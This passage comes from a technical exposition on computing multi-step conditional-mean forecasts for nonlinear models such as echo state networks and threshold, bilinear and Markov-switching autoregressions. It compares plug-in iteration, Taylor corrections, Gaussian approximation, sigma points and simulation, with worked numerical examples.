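E[g(v)] ≥ g(E[v]).

For a concave function, which curves downward, the inequality reverses. The two sides are equal when g is linear over the range of v.

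Here S is concave for positive v and convex for negative v. The argument 1 + e falls on the concave part with probability 0.84. A positive draw of e raises S less than a negative draw of the same size lowers it, because S flattens as v increases. The state is 0.954 if e is 1 and 0 if e is −1, so the average is 0.477, which is below the value of 0.683 at e = 0.

The gap grows with the noise variance. If e has standard deviation s, the two-step forecast is S(1/√(1 + s²)), which is 0.629 for s = 0.5 and 0.345 for s = 2. In the linear model of the previous section, making the noise ten times larger did not change the forecast.

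For small noise, the variance and the curvature of the function are enough to estimate the gap. A Taylor expansion around the mean μ gives

E[g(μ + e)] ≈ g(μ) + ½ g″(μ) s².

In the recurrent unit, the correction at μ = 1 is −0.242s². With s = 0.1, it lowers the forecast by 0.0024, which is accurate to four decimal places. With s = 1, it gives a forecast of 0.441 instead of the true 0.5205, because the later terms of the expansion are no longer negligible. These terms contain higher moments of the noise, so the forecast also depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

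The next table shows the two-step forecast for four distributions of e, all with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Distribution of e | Two-step forecast |
|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.521 |
| 1 or −1, equally likely | 0.477 |
| 2 with probability 0.2, −0.5 with probability 0.8 | 0.506 |
| −2 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.8 | 0.557 |

The last two distributions are mirror images, so the difference between their forecasts comes entirely from the direction of the skew. The first two are symmetric, and their forecasts differ because the normal distribution has more probability near its centre and in its tails.

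A forecaster who checks only one-step forecasts can miss these effects. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, show with a simple process that repeating the one-step forecast can fail at two steps if the one-step mean is nonlinear:

z(t+1) = z(t)² + ε(t+1),

with standard normal ε. Starting from z(T) = 0, the one-step mean is 0, and applying the one-step rule again gives 0² = 0. The true two-step mean is E[ε(T+1)²] = 1. The gap equals the variance of z(T+1).

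Wang and colleagues also note that one-step squared errors identify the conditional mean and the total variance of the noise, but not the noise's distribution. In their process, that distribution affects the mean forecast from the third step onward. With normal noise, the three-step mean starting from zero is 4. If the noise is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the one-step forecasts and their mean squared error do not change, but the three-step mean is 2.

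### A test for a closed form

Some nonlinear models do have exact forecasts at every horizon. A forecaster can recognise many of them by looking for a finite list of functions of the state, f₁(x), …, fₖ(x), with two properties. The target's conditional mean must be a weighted sum of functions on the list, and the expected next value of each function must be a weighted sum of the present values of functions on the same list. If the functions form a vector f(x), the second property is

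E[f(x(t+1)) | x(t)] = Q f(x(t))

for a fixed matrix Q. Taking expectations repeatedly, as in the linear case, gives

E[f(x(T+h)) | x(T)] = Qʰ f(x(T)),

so the forecast at every horizon again comes from a matrix power.

Linear models meet this condition with the functions 1 and x. If x(t+1) = c + ax(t) + η(t+1), where η has mean zero, then the expected next value of 1 is 1 and the expected next value of x is c + ax, so Q = [1 0; c a].

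The same calculation fails for the process z(t+1) = z(t)² + ε(t+1). The expected next value of z is z², so the list must include z². The expected next value of z² is z⁴ + 1, so the list must also include z⁴, then z⁸, and so on without end. Starting from zero with standard normal noise, the means at the first four horizons are 0, 1, 4 and 127, and the last of these involves the eighth moment of the noise. *Moment Closure* (2015) describes the same difficulty for continuous-time systems, where the equation for each moment contains higher moments. The usual remedy is to approximate the high moments with functions of the low ones.

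The recurrent unit fails as well. The expected next value of x is erf(x), and that of erf(x) is a further function with no standard name. No finite set of bounded functions can close the list. Averaging a bounded function f over the next innovation gives ∫ f(S(w)) φ(w − 2x) dw, where φ is the normal density, and this stays bounded over all real x. Averaging with normal weights also never turns two different functions into the same one. On the weighted sums of a finite closed list, averaging would therefore be reversible, so every function on the list, including x, would be the average of some weighted sum of the list. This is impossible for x because it is unbounded over the real numbers.

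A list that passes the test spans an invariant subspace of the Koopman operator, which takes a function of the state and returns its future value in a deterministic system. In a stochastic system, the operator returns the conditional expectation of that value, as *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems* (2026) explains. *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2015) concludes that for the vast majority of nonlinear deterministic systems, no finite-dimensional invariant subspace contains the state itself. One obstacle is that a nonlinear system can have several separate fixed points, which a linear system cannot. Without its noise, the recurrent unit has three, at about −0.94, 0 and 0.94.

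Passing the test is sufficient for exact forecasts at every horizon, but not necessary. Suppose a linear state with persistence 0.8 and standard normal innovations drives a target whose mean is S(x). The state is normal at every horizon, so the formula for the mean of S always applies. Starting from x(T) = 1, the formula gives 0.428 two steps ahead and 0.306 three steps ahead. The scale of S differs at each horizon, so no finite list is closed, but the formula is still exact.

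### Nonlinear models that pass

Kock and Teräsvirta work out a similar case in which the target depends on the square of a linear input. The input follows x(t) = βx(t−1) + η(t), where η has variance σ², and the target is

y(t) = θ₁x(t−1) + θ₂x(t−1)² + ε(t).

The list is 1, x and x². The expected next value of x is βx and that of x² is β²x² + σ², so nothing outside the list appears. For h of at least 2, the forecast is

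θ₁βʰ⁻¹x(T) + θ₂[β²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾x(T)² + (1 + β² + … + β²⁽ʰ⁻²⁾)σ²].

With β = 0.8, θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and x(T) = 1, the forecasts for the first three periods are 1.5, 1.62 and 1.66. The variance of the input noise contributes 0.5 to the second forecast, and doubling the variance would raise that forecast to 2.12. The skewness of the noise has no effect, because the expected value of the square depends only on the first two moments.

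This model and the explosive process above both contain a square, but here the squared value affects only the target. It does not feed back into the state equation, so the powers do not build up with each step.

Bilinear models can also pass. Another of Kock and Teräsvirta's examples is

y(t) = ε(t) + γ₁y(t−1)ε(t−1) + γ₂y(t−2)ε(t−2).

Let w(t) = y(t)ε(t). The next value of y is its predictable part plus ε, so the expected next value of w is σ², the variance of ε, whatever the past values. The functions 1, w(t) and w(t−1) therefore form a closed list. The forecasts are γ₁w(T) + γ₂w(T−1) at one step, γ₁σ² + γ₂w(T) at two, and the long-run mean, (γ₁ + γ₂)σ², at every later horizon. With γ₁ = 0.3, γ₂ = 0.2, σ² = 1, w(T) = 2 and w(T−1) = −1, the forecasts are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5.

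Markov-switching autoregressions are more common in economics. The coefficients depend on an unobserved regime, such as expansion or recession, which changes at random with fixed probabilities. For one lag,

y(t) = c(s) + a(s) y(t−1) + ε(t),

where s is the regime at time t. The model multiplies one random quantity by another, since both a(s) and y(t−1) are uncertain from two steps on. It passes because the next regime depends on the present regime but not on y. The list consists of an indicator for each regime, equal to 1 in that regime and 0 otherwise, and the product of each indicator with y. Two regimes require four functions.

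Suppose that an expansion continues with probability 0.9 and a recession with probability 0.7. The constants are 1 and −1, and the autoregressive coefficients are 0.5 and 0.2. The latest value is y(T) = 1, and the forecaster puts the probability of a present expansion at 0.8. For the next period this probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The contributions to the forecast are

- expansion: 0.78 × (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.17,
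- recession: 0.22 × (−1 + 0.2 × 1) = −0.176,

which add up to 0.994. To go one step further, the forecaster has to carry the two contributions forward separately:

- expansion: 0.768 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1.17 − 0.3 × 0.176) = 1.268,
- recession: 0.232 × (−1) + 0.2 × (0.1 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.176) = −0.233.

Here 0.768 and 0.232 are the regime probabilities two periods ahead. The forecast is 1.035. Multiplying the total of 0.994 by the average coefficient would give only 0.964, because this leaves out the tendency of high values of y to occur in expansions, which tend to continue and have the larger coefficient.

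Threshold autoregressions look similar but generally fail the test. Their regime depends on whether y was above a threshold d periods earlier. For the first d steps, the values that determine the regimes are already known, so the model behaves like a linear one with known coefficients, and its conditional mean can be computed exactly. After that, the regime depends on a future value of y. The expected value of the regime indicator is then a smooth function of y, and taking the expectation of that function gives another function, as in the recurrent unit.

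Polynomial processes are the largest class that passes. *Polynomial processes and their applications to mathematical finance* (Cuchiero, Keller-Ressel and Teichmann, 2008) defines them in continuous time as processes for which the expected future value of any polynomial in the state is a polynomial of the same or lower degree in the present state. All polynomials up to a given degree then form a closed list, and a matrix exponential replaces the matrix power. The class includes many models of share prices and interest rates in which the variance changes with the state.

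Augustyniak, Badescu and Zhang (2026) set out the discrete-time version in *Polynomial-Preserving Processes and Volatility Modelling in Discrete Time*. A state with two variables has six polynomials up to degree two (1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂²), so a six-by-six matrix gives the means, variances and covariance at every horizon. The matrix stays the same size as the horizon lengthens but grows with the number of state variables. Thirty state variables require 496 polynomials for degree two and 46,376 for degree four.

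Polynomial processes can be flexible enough for demanding data. For S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2023, Augustyniak and colleagues reduced average weekly pricing errors by about 8% to 41% compared with simpler special cases of their models. They measured the fit to option prices and did not compare forecasts of macroeconomic series.

The definition also limits what these models can describe, because for polynomials of degree one it requires the expected next state to be a linear function of the present state plus a constant. A polynomial process therefore cannot have the nonlinear feedback in the mean that distinguishes a recurrent network, although its variance can be nonlinear in the present state and its target can be a polynomial in the state.

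These formulas start from the present values of the functions on the list. If the state is hidden, the forecaster needs the expected values of those functions given the data, and these may have no exact formula even when Q is known. The Markov-switching model is manageable because a simple recursion gives the regime probabilities. For polynomial processes, Kallsen and Richert (2025, *Filtering of partially observed polynomial processes in discrete and continuous time*) use normal processes with the same first two moments, so that the standard linear filters apply.

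### What "no closed form" means

The conditional mean of an echo state network exists at every horizon. Each element of the state stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there, so W′x(T+h−1) is bounded and has a finite mean for any distribution of the inputs. Given that distribution, a computer can approximate the mean as closely as the forecaster likes. But the network lacks a general formula that gives the mean in a fixed number of standard operations, as the matrix power does for linear models.

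Which operations count as standard is partly a matter of convention. The value erf(0.5) is an integral, and it counts as a closed form because mathematicians have named and tabulated the function. The two-step mean with tanh is just as smooth and well defined. The distinction matters little in practice for a single innovation, since 21 evaluations gave the three-step mean of the recurrent unit to three decimal places.

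Longer horizons are not much harder to forecast when the model has one state variable. The forecaster computes the two-step mean for a grid of starting states, averages those values to obtain the three-step mean for the same grid, and continues one horizon at a time, with each horizon adding the same amount of work. With 30 state variables this is infeasible, because even ten grid points per variable would require 10³⁰ starting states.

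Integrating directly over the innovations avoids the grid of states, but the number of combinations rises quickly with the horizon. With 21 points per innovation, a model with one input requires 9,261 combinations at four steps. The network with ten inputs requires 21³⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁹. Wu and Politis make the same objection to a numerical integration method that Pemberton proposed in 1987 for nonlinear autoregressions. They add that the method requires knowing the innovation distribution, which forecasters rarely do.

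A faster exact method for all such models is unlikely. Kuang and Lin note that computing the exact output distribution of a neural network with random inputs is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. A recurrent network run forward for several periods resembles a network with one layer per period. The result applies only to exact computation in the worst case, so good approximations to the mean of a particular network may still exist.

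## Iterating the one-step model

The way to approximate the multi-step mean that takes the least computation is to set every future innovation to zero, which removes the integral. This is called plug-in iteration, or the naive or skeleton forecast. The forecaster feeds each prediction back into the model as if it were an observation until the path reaches period T+h. The result is the exact conditional mean in a linear model, but in a nonlinear model it differs from that mean by an amount that depends on the noise, the curvature of the model and the horizon.

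### The closed loop of an echo state network

An echo state network that forecasts GDP growth cannot simply feed its output back, because its inputs are other series, such as share prices. Ballarin and colleagues solve this with the input equation introduced above, z(t+1) = V′x(t) + u(t+1). Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network through the data to obtain the states x(1), …, x(T).
2. Estimate W with a ridge regression of y(t+1) on x(t), and V with a second ridge regression of z(t+1) on the same states.
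3. Put the predicted input V′x in place of the unobserved one, so that the update depends on the state alone: F\*(x) = αx + (1 − α) tanh((A + CV′)x + ζ).
4. Apply F\* to x(T) h − 1 times and multiply the result by W′.

The second regression adds little work because the states do not depend on W or V. Forecasting four quarters ahead requires applying F\* three times with quarterly inputs and nine times with monthly ones.

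The approximation enters in step 3. The exact mean of the next state is the integral of G(x(T), u) over the distribution of u, where G is the update with the input equation substituted in. Ballarin and colleagues replace it as follows:

∫ G(x(T), u) q(u) du ≈ G(x(T), E[u]) = G(x(T), 0) = F\*(x(T)).

The left side is the expectation of a function, and the right side is the same function evaluated at the expectation. Kock and Teräsvirta point out that the two sides are equal when the function is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, but not in general. The final multiplication by W′ is linear, so it adds no further error.

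For forecasts three or more steps ahead, plug-in iteration makes the substitution more than once. The exact calculation averages G over all possible values of x(T+1) and over the next innovation. Plug-in iteration applies G to a single value of x(T+1), which already differs from the mean. Ballarin and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution requires implicit assumptions about the distribution of u, but they do not examine them and rely instead on the same loop's success in forecasting deterministic systems.

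Feeding predictions back also changes the stability of the network. The condition ‖A‖ < 1 is sufficient for the echo state property only while data drive the network. In the closed loop, the relevant matrix is A + CV′, which can have a norm above 1 even if A does not. For example, a network with one state, no leak and no constant satisfies the condition if A = 0.8. With C = 1 and V = 0.5, its closed-loop update is tanh(1.3x), and the state settles at 0.75 or −0.75, depending on the sign of its starting value.

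### The cost of ignoring the noise

The conditional means of the previous section's recurrent unit, x(t+1) = S(2x(t) + e(t+1)) with x(T) = 0.5, are known, so we can compare iterated forecasts with them. Setting e to zero gives forecasts of S(1) = 0.683 at two steps and S(2 × 0.683) = 0.828 at three.

| Horizon | Conditional mean | Plug-in forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.5205 | 0.683 |
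| 3 | 0.475 | 0.828 |
| 4 | 0.423 | 0.902 |

From the second period on, the plug-in forecast rises to the fixed point near 0.94 and stays there, while the conditional mean falls by about 11% per period and tends to zero. A normal innovation can move the state from any value to near any other, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. The distribution of the state then becomes symmetric around zero, because reversing the signs of the state and the innovation reverses the sign of the next state.

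Excluding the noise in y, the mean squared error of the plug-in forecast is 12% higher than that of the conditional mean at two steps and about 35% higher at three. In the long run it is at least 88% higher, because the squared bias is 0.94² = 0.88 and the variance of a state between −1 and 1 cannot exceed 1.

Correcting the one-step rule and then iterating it does not help much. The exact mean of the next state, given the present state x, is erf(x). Applying erf twice gives 0.538 at three steps, still well above 0.475, and further applications settle near 0.617. The rule is exact when the state is known, but from the second application on the state is uncertain, so the rule has to be averaged over the state's distribution.

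### When plug-in iteration is accurate

For a tanh network, a short calculation shows how much noise the method tolerates. Let μ be the predictable part of the argument of tanh for one element of the state, and let s be the standard deviation that the innovations add to it. For small s,

E[tanh(μ + e)] ≈ tanh(μ) [1 − (1 − tanh²(μ)) s²].

The plug-in value tanh(μ) is therefore too large in absolute value, by a fraction of at most about s², which is 4% for s = 0.2 and 1% for s = 0.1. The modeller influences s through the scale of the input matrix C. Small inputs keep tanh in its nearly straight middle section, where the network behaves like a linear model. A leak rate α near 1 has a similar effect, because the update is linear in the part of the old state that carries over.

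These gaps are for one update, and they usually grow with more updates. They grow faster when the noise can move the state far from the plug-in path. If the recurrent unit's innovation standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1, the plug-in forecast still settles near 0.94 and the conditional mean still eventually tends to zero. But a state near 0.94 changes sign only after a shock of almost 19 standard deviations, or several very large ones in a row, so the plug-in forecast is nearly exact at any horizon of practical interest.

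A deterministic system has no innovations to ignore, so iterating the true one-step rule from a known present state gives the future path exactly. Plug-in iteration is thus the natural method for such systems, and most research on echo state networks has used it to forecast them. The remaining error comes from the difference between the fitted rule and the true one.

### Error growth in chaotic systems

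Abbajee, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Error Bounds and Periodic-Point Approximation in Autonomous Echo State Networks*, derive how this error accumulates. Let E(k) be the forecast error after k steps. Suppose the fitted rule makes a new error of at most ε at each step, and the true rule enlarges the distance between two points by at most a factor L. Then

E(k+1) ≤ ε + L E(k).

If E(0) = 0, the error after n steps is at most ε(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). If L is below 1, this bound stays below ε/(1 − L) at every horizon. If L equals 1, the bound is nε, and if L exceeds 1, it grows geometrically.

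Chaotic systems are in the last category, because nearby paths separate at an exponential rate on average. The rate is the largest Lyapunov exponent λ, so a small error grows by a factor of about e^λ per step. This is usually much less than the worst case L. For the logistic map x(t+1) = 3.91x(t)(1 − x(t)), L is 4.08 but e^λ is only 1.63. Abbajee and colleagues replace L by e^λ and ask when the error reaches the size D of the region that the data occupy. The answer is

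n = (1/λ) ln(1 + (e^λ − 1)D/ε).

Better one-step forecasts extend this horizon only slowly. For the logistic map, making ε ten times smaller adds 2.30/0.491 = 4.7 steps.

Abbajee and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of three noise-free systems. For one network per system, the next table shows two predictions of the step at which the error reaches 10% of D, one based on the largest one-step error and the other on the median. The last column shows the step at which the median error across starting points reached that level.

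| System | Growth per step | Predicted, largest error | Predicted, median error | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | 1.63 | 31.5 | 36.6 | 32 |
| Hénon map | 1.53 | 40.1 | 48.3 | 55 |
| Lorenz system | 1.09 | 32.5 | 92.2 | 115 |

The observed figures are best cases, because each comes from the network with the longest horizon among the 50 for that system. The formula is a rule of thumb, unlike the geometric bound, which held in all of almost 3.5 million checks. For the Lorenz system, the largest one-step error was 207 times the median, so the prediction depends heavily on which of these two errors the forecaster uses.

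A theoretical result by Grigoryeva, Louw and Ortega (2024), in *Forecasting causal dynamics with universal reservoirs*, uses the Lyapunov exponent of the trained network instead of the true system's. This is more practical, since a forecaster can calculate it without knowing the true system. Up to a finite horizon, the forecast error t periods ahead is at most

ε(1 + 2L_h L_z R e^{t(λ + δ)}),

where L_h and L_z measure how strongly the output responds to the state and the state to the input, δ is a small positive constant, and R is a constant that depends on the starting point. The theorem guarantees that R exists but does not give its value, so Grigoryeva and colleagues estimated it from forecast errors.

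They tested the bound on networks with 1,000 state variables. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, in which a small error grows by a factor of e, is a natural unit for comparing such systems. For the Lorenz system, the errors grew at close to the predicted rate until they reached the size of the attractor, the region to which the system's paths converge. This took almost 9 Lyapunov times when the network observed all three variables and about 7 when it observed only one. It took about 5 for the Rössler system, another standard chaotic system.

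The bound would be far too pessimistic without Lyapunov exponents. A simpler version that omits them multiplies the error at each step by L_x + L_h L_z, where L_x measures how strongly the state responds to its own past. In the first Lorenz experiment, L_h was 0.22 and L_z was 82, so this factor was at least 18, whereas the measured exponent implies growth of only 1.8% per step. The simpler version is useful when the factor is below 1, because the error then stays within a fixed limit at all horizons. For example, with L_x = 0.5 and L_h L_z = 0.3, it never exceeds 2.5 times the one-step error.

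A lower one-step error does not guarantee a longer forecast horizon. Grigoryeva and colleagues note that a closer fit may require a more irregular closed loop with a larger Lyapunov exponent. They also found that small changes in the ridge penalty could considerably change the multi-step results. This is a concern in economic applications where researchers choose the penalty by one-step errors alone, as Ballarin and colleagues do.

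Once the error is as large as the attractor, plug-in iteration forecasts poorly even for a deterministic system, because the simulated path keeps fluctuating like the real one but is unrelated to it. Two unrelated series with the same mean and variance have an expected squared difference of twice that variance, while forecasting the long-run mean gives an expected squared error equal to the variance. A forecaster who minimises squared error should therefore move toward the mean as the horizon approaches this point. More precisely, if the present state is slightly uncertain, the conditional mean is an average over the paths from all possible present states.

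Economic series are much harder to forecast one step ahead than the series in these experiments. The networks for the logistic map had one-step errors around a hundred-millionth of the range of the data. If the one-step error were 10% of the range, the formula would give a horizon of about four steps. In addition, most of the one-step error in GDP growth comes from innovations, which training cannot remove. Success with the Lorenz system is therefore weak evidence that setting u to zero is harmless when forecasting GDP.

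### Taylor corrections

The obvious repair is to carry forward a variance as well as a mean. Suppose the argument of S next period has mean m and variance P. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the mean of the new state, and a first-order expansion gives its variance:

mean ≈ S(m) + ½ S″(m) P,

variance ≈ S′(m)² P.

In the recurrent unit, the first argument has m = 1 and P = 1, which gives the two-step forecast of 0.441 from the previous section. The correction has the right sign but is about 50% too large.

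Repeating the correction makes the forecast worse. If the state has mean 0.441 and variance 0.234, the next argument has mean 0.881 and variance 4 × 0.234 + 1 = 1.94. The three-step forecast is then 0.160, and the four-step forecast is −0.145, although the conditional mean is still 0.423. By that point the formula gives the state a variance of 1.88, which is impossible for a variable between −1 and 1.

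Engineers have long used the same expansion in the extended Kalman filter, which linearises a nonlinear model around the latest state estimate. *Nonlinear Bayesian Estimation* (2017), a review of such filters, reports that the filter performs worse when the nonlinearity is strong. When the noise is small, however, the correction is accurate and takes little computation.

### Treating each distribution as normal

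The Gaussian approximation replaces the expansion with an average over the whole range of the argument. At each step, the forecaster calculates the mean and variance of the new state, then treats the state as normal with that mean and variance in the next step.

This is exact two steps ahead for the recurrent unit, because the argument 1 + e is normal. The state x(T+1) has mean 0.5205 and variance 0.223, so the next argument has mean 1.041 and variance 4 × 0.223 + 1 = 1.892. If that argument were normal, the mean of S would be S(1.041/√2.892) = 0.460, which is the three-step forecast. The forecast differs from the conditional mean, 0.475, because x(T+1) is not normal.

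The error grows with each further step, though much more slowly than with the Taylor correction. The four-step forecast is 0.384, against a conditional mean of 0.423. At long horizons the approximation correctly converges to zero, but too fast, at 22% per period instead of 11%.

For an echo state network, the approximation requires only one- and two-dimensional integrals, however many elements the state has. Each element depends on the old state and the innovations only through the argument of its tanh, which is a single number. If the old state and the innovations are normal, that number is normal too, so computing the element's mean takes a one-dimensional integral. The covariances take a two-dimensional integral for each pair of elements. A state with 30 elements has 435 pairs, and one with 120 has 7,140.

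### A recursion for threshold models

The Gaussian approximation has explicit formulas for threshold autoregressions. Clements and Smith (1997), in *The Performance of Alternative Forecasting Methods for SETAR Models*, call this approximation the normal forecast error method. They credit Al-Qassam and Lane with its original form and De Gooijer and De Bruin with extending it to threshold models.

Suppose that y(t+1) equals a₁ + b₁y(t) plus noise when y(t) is at or below a threshold r, and a₂ + b₂y(t) plus noise when it is above. The noise has variance σ² in both regimes. Let the forecast distribution for one period have mean m and standard deviation s, and write c = (r − m)/s. If the distribution is normal, the probability of the lower regime is p = Φ(c), where Φ is the normal distribution function and φ its density. The mean forecast for the next period is

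p(a₁ + b₁m) + (1 − p)(a₂ + b₂m) + (b₂ − b₁) s φ(c).

The first two terms average the forecasts of the two regimes. The third term is needed because y is on average above m when it exceeds the threshold and below m otherwise, so the two slopes apply to different average values.

The recursion also needs the next variance. The expected square of the next value is

p[(a₁ + b₁m)² + b₁²s²] + (1 − p)[(a₂ + b₂m)² + b₂²s²] + s φ(c)[(b₂² − b₁²)(m + r) + 2(a₂b₂ − a₁b₁)] + σ²,

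and subtracting the squared mean gives the variance.

With r = 0, no constants, slopes of −0.8 below the threshold and 0.6 above it, and noise with standard deviation 0.5, the one-step forecast from y(T) = 1 is 0.6. For the second step, c = −1.2 and p = 0.115, and the three terms are −0.055, 0.319 and 0.136. Their sum, 0.399, is the exact two-step forecast because y(T+1) is normal. The plug-in forecast is 0.36.

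The recursion then gives y(T+2) a standard deviation of 0.56. The three-step forecast is 0.349, within 0.002 of the value from numerical integration, while the plug-in forecast is 0.216. The plug-in forecast is lower because it assumes that the series stays in the upper regime, when there is a substantial chance that it falls below zero and the negative slope then pushes it back up.

The method works well here because the noise is normal and moderate in size. Clements and Smith warn that it may not suit other noise distributions, and they cite De Gooijer and De Bruin's finding that it performs worse as the noise variance rises.

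### Sigma points and numerical integration

When no explicit formula exists, the forecaster can approximate the averages with a weighted sum over a few chosen points. The unscented transform, the most common version, uses points that match the mean and covariance of the uncertain quantities. *Moment-Based Exact Uncertainty Propagation Through Nonlinear Stochastic Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes it for a model with both an uncertain state and noise. If the state and noise have n elements in total, the transform uses 2n + 1 "sigma points". One is at the mean, and the others lie in pairs on either side of it, √c standard deviations away if the elements are uncorrelated. The forecaster chooses the constant c.

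For one innovation with mean 0 and variance 1, a common choice is c = 3. The points are 0 and ±√3, with weights of 2/3 and 1/6 each. The two-step forecast for the recurrent unit is then

⅔ S(1) + ⅙ S(1 + √3) + ⅙ S(1 − √3) = 0.531.

This is much closer to 0.5205 than the Taylor correction is, and the method requires no derivatives. With normal uncertainty, it matches the Taylor expansion of the mean to third order.

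Three steps ahead, both the state and the innovation are uncertain. The innovation enters inside S, so the forecaster cannot just add its variance at the end. *An Unscented PrO Kalman Filter* (2026) gives the standard remedy of treating the innovation as an extra element of the state. This takes five points and gives a forecast of 0.407, which is worse than the 0.460 from exact averaging over a normal distribution because none of the five points shifts the state and the innovation together.

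*Uncertainty-Aware Task Allocation for Distributed Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes the unscented transform as a multi-dimensional form of Gaussian quadrature, a numerical integration method in which both the points and their weights are chosen for accuracy. In one dimension, adding points quickly improves the result, and five points give a two-step forecast of 0.521, almost exactly the correct value. In several dimensions, a full grid again requires too many points.

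The next table compares the work per period for an echo state network with 30 states and 10 inputs.

| Method | Work per period |
|---|---|
| Plug-in iteration | 1 update of the state |
| Taylor correction | 1 update and 1,200 first derivatives, plus second derivatives |
| Unscented transform | 81 updates |
| Gaussian approximation, element by element | 30 one-dimensional and 435 two-dimensional integrals |
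| Gaussian approximation, full grid with 3 points per dimension | 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹ updates |

The total computation for each of these methods grows linearly with the horizon. After every step, they summarise the uncertainty in a mean and a covariance matrix, so the next step starts from a problem of the same size. Exact integration over all innovations keeps the full distribution, so its computation multiplies with every period. The mean and covariance discard skewness and separate peaks, which no choice of integration points can recover. With more points, the Gaussian approximation to the recurrent unit improves only to 0.460 at three steps.

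### Signs of failure

The easiest failure to notice is a forecast path that explodes. Kock and Teräsvirta report that estimated polynomial models in past values of the series are generally explosive and not useful for forecasting, except possibly in the very short run. For example, under the rule z(t+1) = z(t)², a starting value of 1.5 grows to 2.25, 5.06, 25.6 and 657. Threshold models can also explode if the estimated slopes are too large. In their simulations, Clements and Smith required both slopes and their product to be below 1, because a few explosive forecasts would otherwise have dominated the average squared error.

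Some forecasters instead screen the forecasts after computing them. In a large comparison described by Kock and Teräsvirta, Stock and Watson replaced any forecast outside the range of the sample with the sample mean. Swanson and White had earlier used a similar rule, which they called an "insanity filter". Such a filter limits the errors from extreme forecasts, but it cannot detect a wrong forecast that looks reasonable.

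A forecast path can also be stable but wrong. With standard normal noise added to the squaring rule, the plug-in forecast from zero stays at zero, while the conditional mean grows without bound.

In an echo state network the state is bounded, but the forecast can become very large if the output weights are large. Abbajee and colleagues fitted their networks without a ridge penalty, and the norms of the output weights ranged from 5,800 to 22,000. With weights this large, tiny differences in the state produce large differences in the forecast. A ridge penalty reduces the weights but increases the one-step error.

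False fixed points are harder to spot because the forecasts look stable. In the recurrent unit, the plug-in path that starts at 0.01 rises above 0.93 within 15 periods, and the path that starts at −0.01 falls below −0.93 in the same time. The conditional means from these two starts always stay close to each other and to zero. A forecaster can test for this problem by running the closed loop for a long time from several starting states and comparing the final forecasts with the average of the data. In a stationary model, the conditional mean at long horizons should be the same from every start and equal to the long-run average. Plug-in iteration does not ensure either property, even with a single fixed point, because the output at the fixed point of F\* is generally not the average output.

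Closed loops may also have fixed points and cycles outside the range of the training data. Abbajee and colleagues searched their networks for fixed points and short cycles, and also for cycles of length 16 in the Lorenz case. Of the 105 solutions they found, 61 had paths that stayed within the region covered by the data, and none of these was spurious. The other 44 had paths that left the region. A few of these were close to genuine equilibria just outside it, but most had outputs far from it. If one of these distant solutions is stable, a forecast path that drifts out of the region could settle there.

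In methods that carry a variance, the forecaster can use it to detect the problem. With the Taylor correction, an estimated variance above the largest possible value means that the expansion has left the range where it is valid. For the recurrent unit, the largest possible state variance is 1, but the estimate passes this at the fourth step and reaches about 5 at the fifth. The slope of the noise-free update is 1.596 at zero, and the linearised recursion squares it, so near zero it multiplies the state variance by about 2.55 each period and then adds more for the new innovation. The true variance stays below 1 because S, unlike a straight line, flattens at both ends. The forecaster has to check the estimate at every step because it can fall again. By the seventh step it is almost zero, since the faulty mean has moved to where S is flat.

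The unscented transform can produce the opposite error, a negative variance. With c = 3, the central point has weight 1 − n/3, which is negative when n, the number of uncertain elements, exceeds three. For the network with 30 states and 10 inputs, this weight is −12.3, so the forecast depends on large terms of opposite sign cancelling. Setting c = n gives the central point zero weight and avoids negative variances, but with n = 40 it places the other points more than six standard deviations from the mean, where tanh is often flat.

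One-step accuracy does not reveal these problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that reducing the one-step error is not enough if the iterated model enlarges small deviations. *Stabilizing autoregressive forecasts in chaotic systems via multi-rate latent recurrence* (2026) evaluates models on how their errors grow in long closed-loop runs as well as on one-step accuracy. With economic data, the corresponding check is to forecast from many past dates and average the errors at each horizon. If the average error is near zero at one step but moves steadily away from zero as the horizon lengthens, the neglected noise is a likely cause, although a misspecified model can produce the same pattern.

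## Simulating future paths

The Gaussian approximation reduces the distribution of the future state to a mean and a variance after every step. Simulation keeps the whole distribution by drawing many paths with random innovations, then averages over them to forecast the mean. Plug-in iteration is the special case in which every innovation is zero.

For an echo state network with the input equation z(t+1) = V′x(t) + u(t+1), the procedure has six steps:

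1. Compute the present state x(T) from the data.
2. Draw an innovation vector u and add it to the predicted input V′x(T).
3. Put the resulting input into the update to obtain x(T+1).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with a new draw each period, until the path reaches x(T+h−1).
5. Multiply this state by W′.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N paths, all starting from x(T), and average the results.

In the recurrent unit x(t+1) = S(2x(t) + e(t+1)) with x(T) = 0.5, suppose the first two draws of e are 0.3 and −1.1. The state moves to S(1.3) = 0.806 and then to S(2 × 0.806 − 1.1) = 0.392. On a second path, with draws of −0.8 and 0.5, it moves to 0.159 and then 0.586. Averaging the two paths gives forecasts of 0.482 at two steps and 0.489 at three, while the conditional means are 0.5205 and 0.475.

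### How many paths are enough

Each path is an independent draw from the model's distribution of the future, so its expected value is the conditional mean given by the multi-step integral. By the law of large numbers, the average over paths converges to that mean as the number of paths grows. Wu and Politis prove that this convergence holds with probability one for nonlinear autoregressions with a known model and innovation distribution.

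If the result of a single path has standard deviation σ, the average of N independent paths has standard error σ/√N. In the recurrent unit, x(T+1) has a standard deviation of 0.472, so 1,000 paths give a standard error of 0.015 at two steps. Halving the standard error takes four times as many paths, and gaining one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many.

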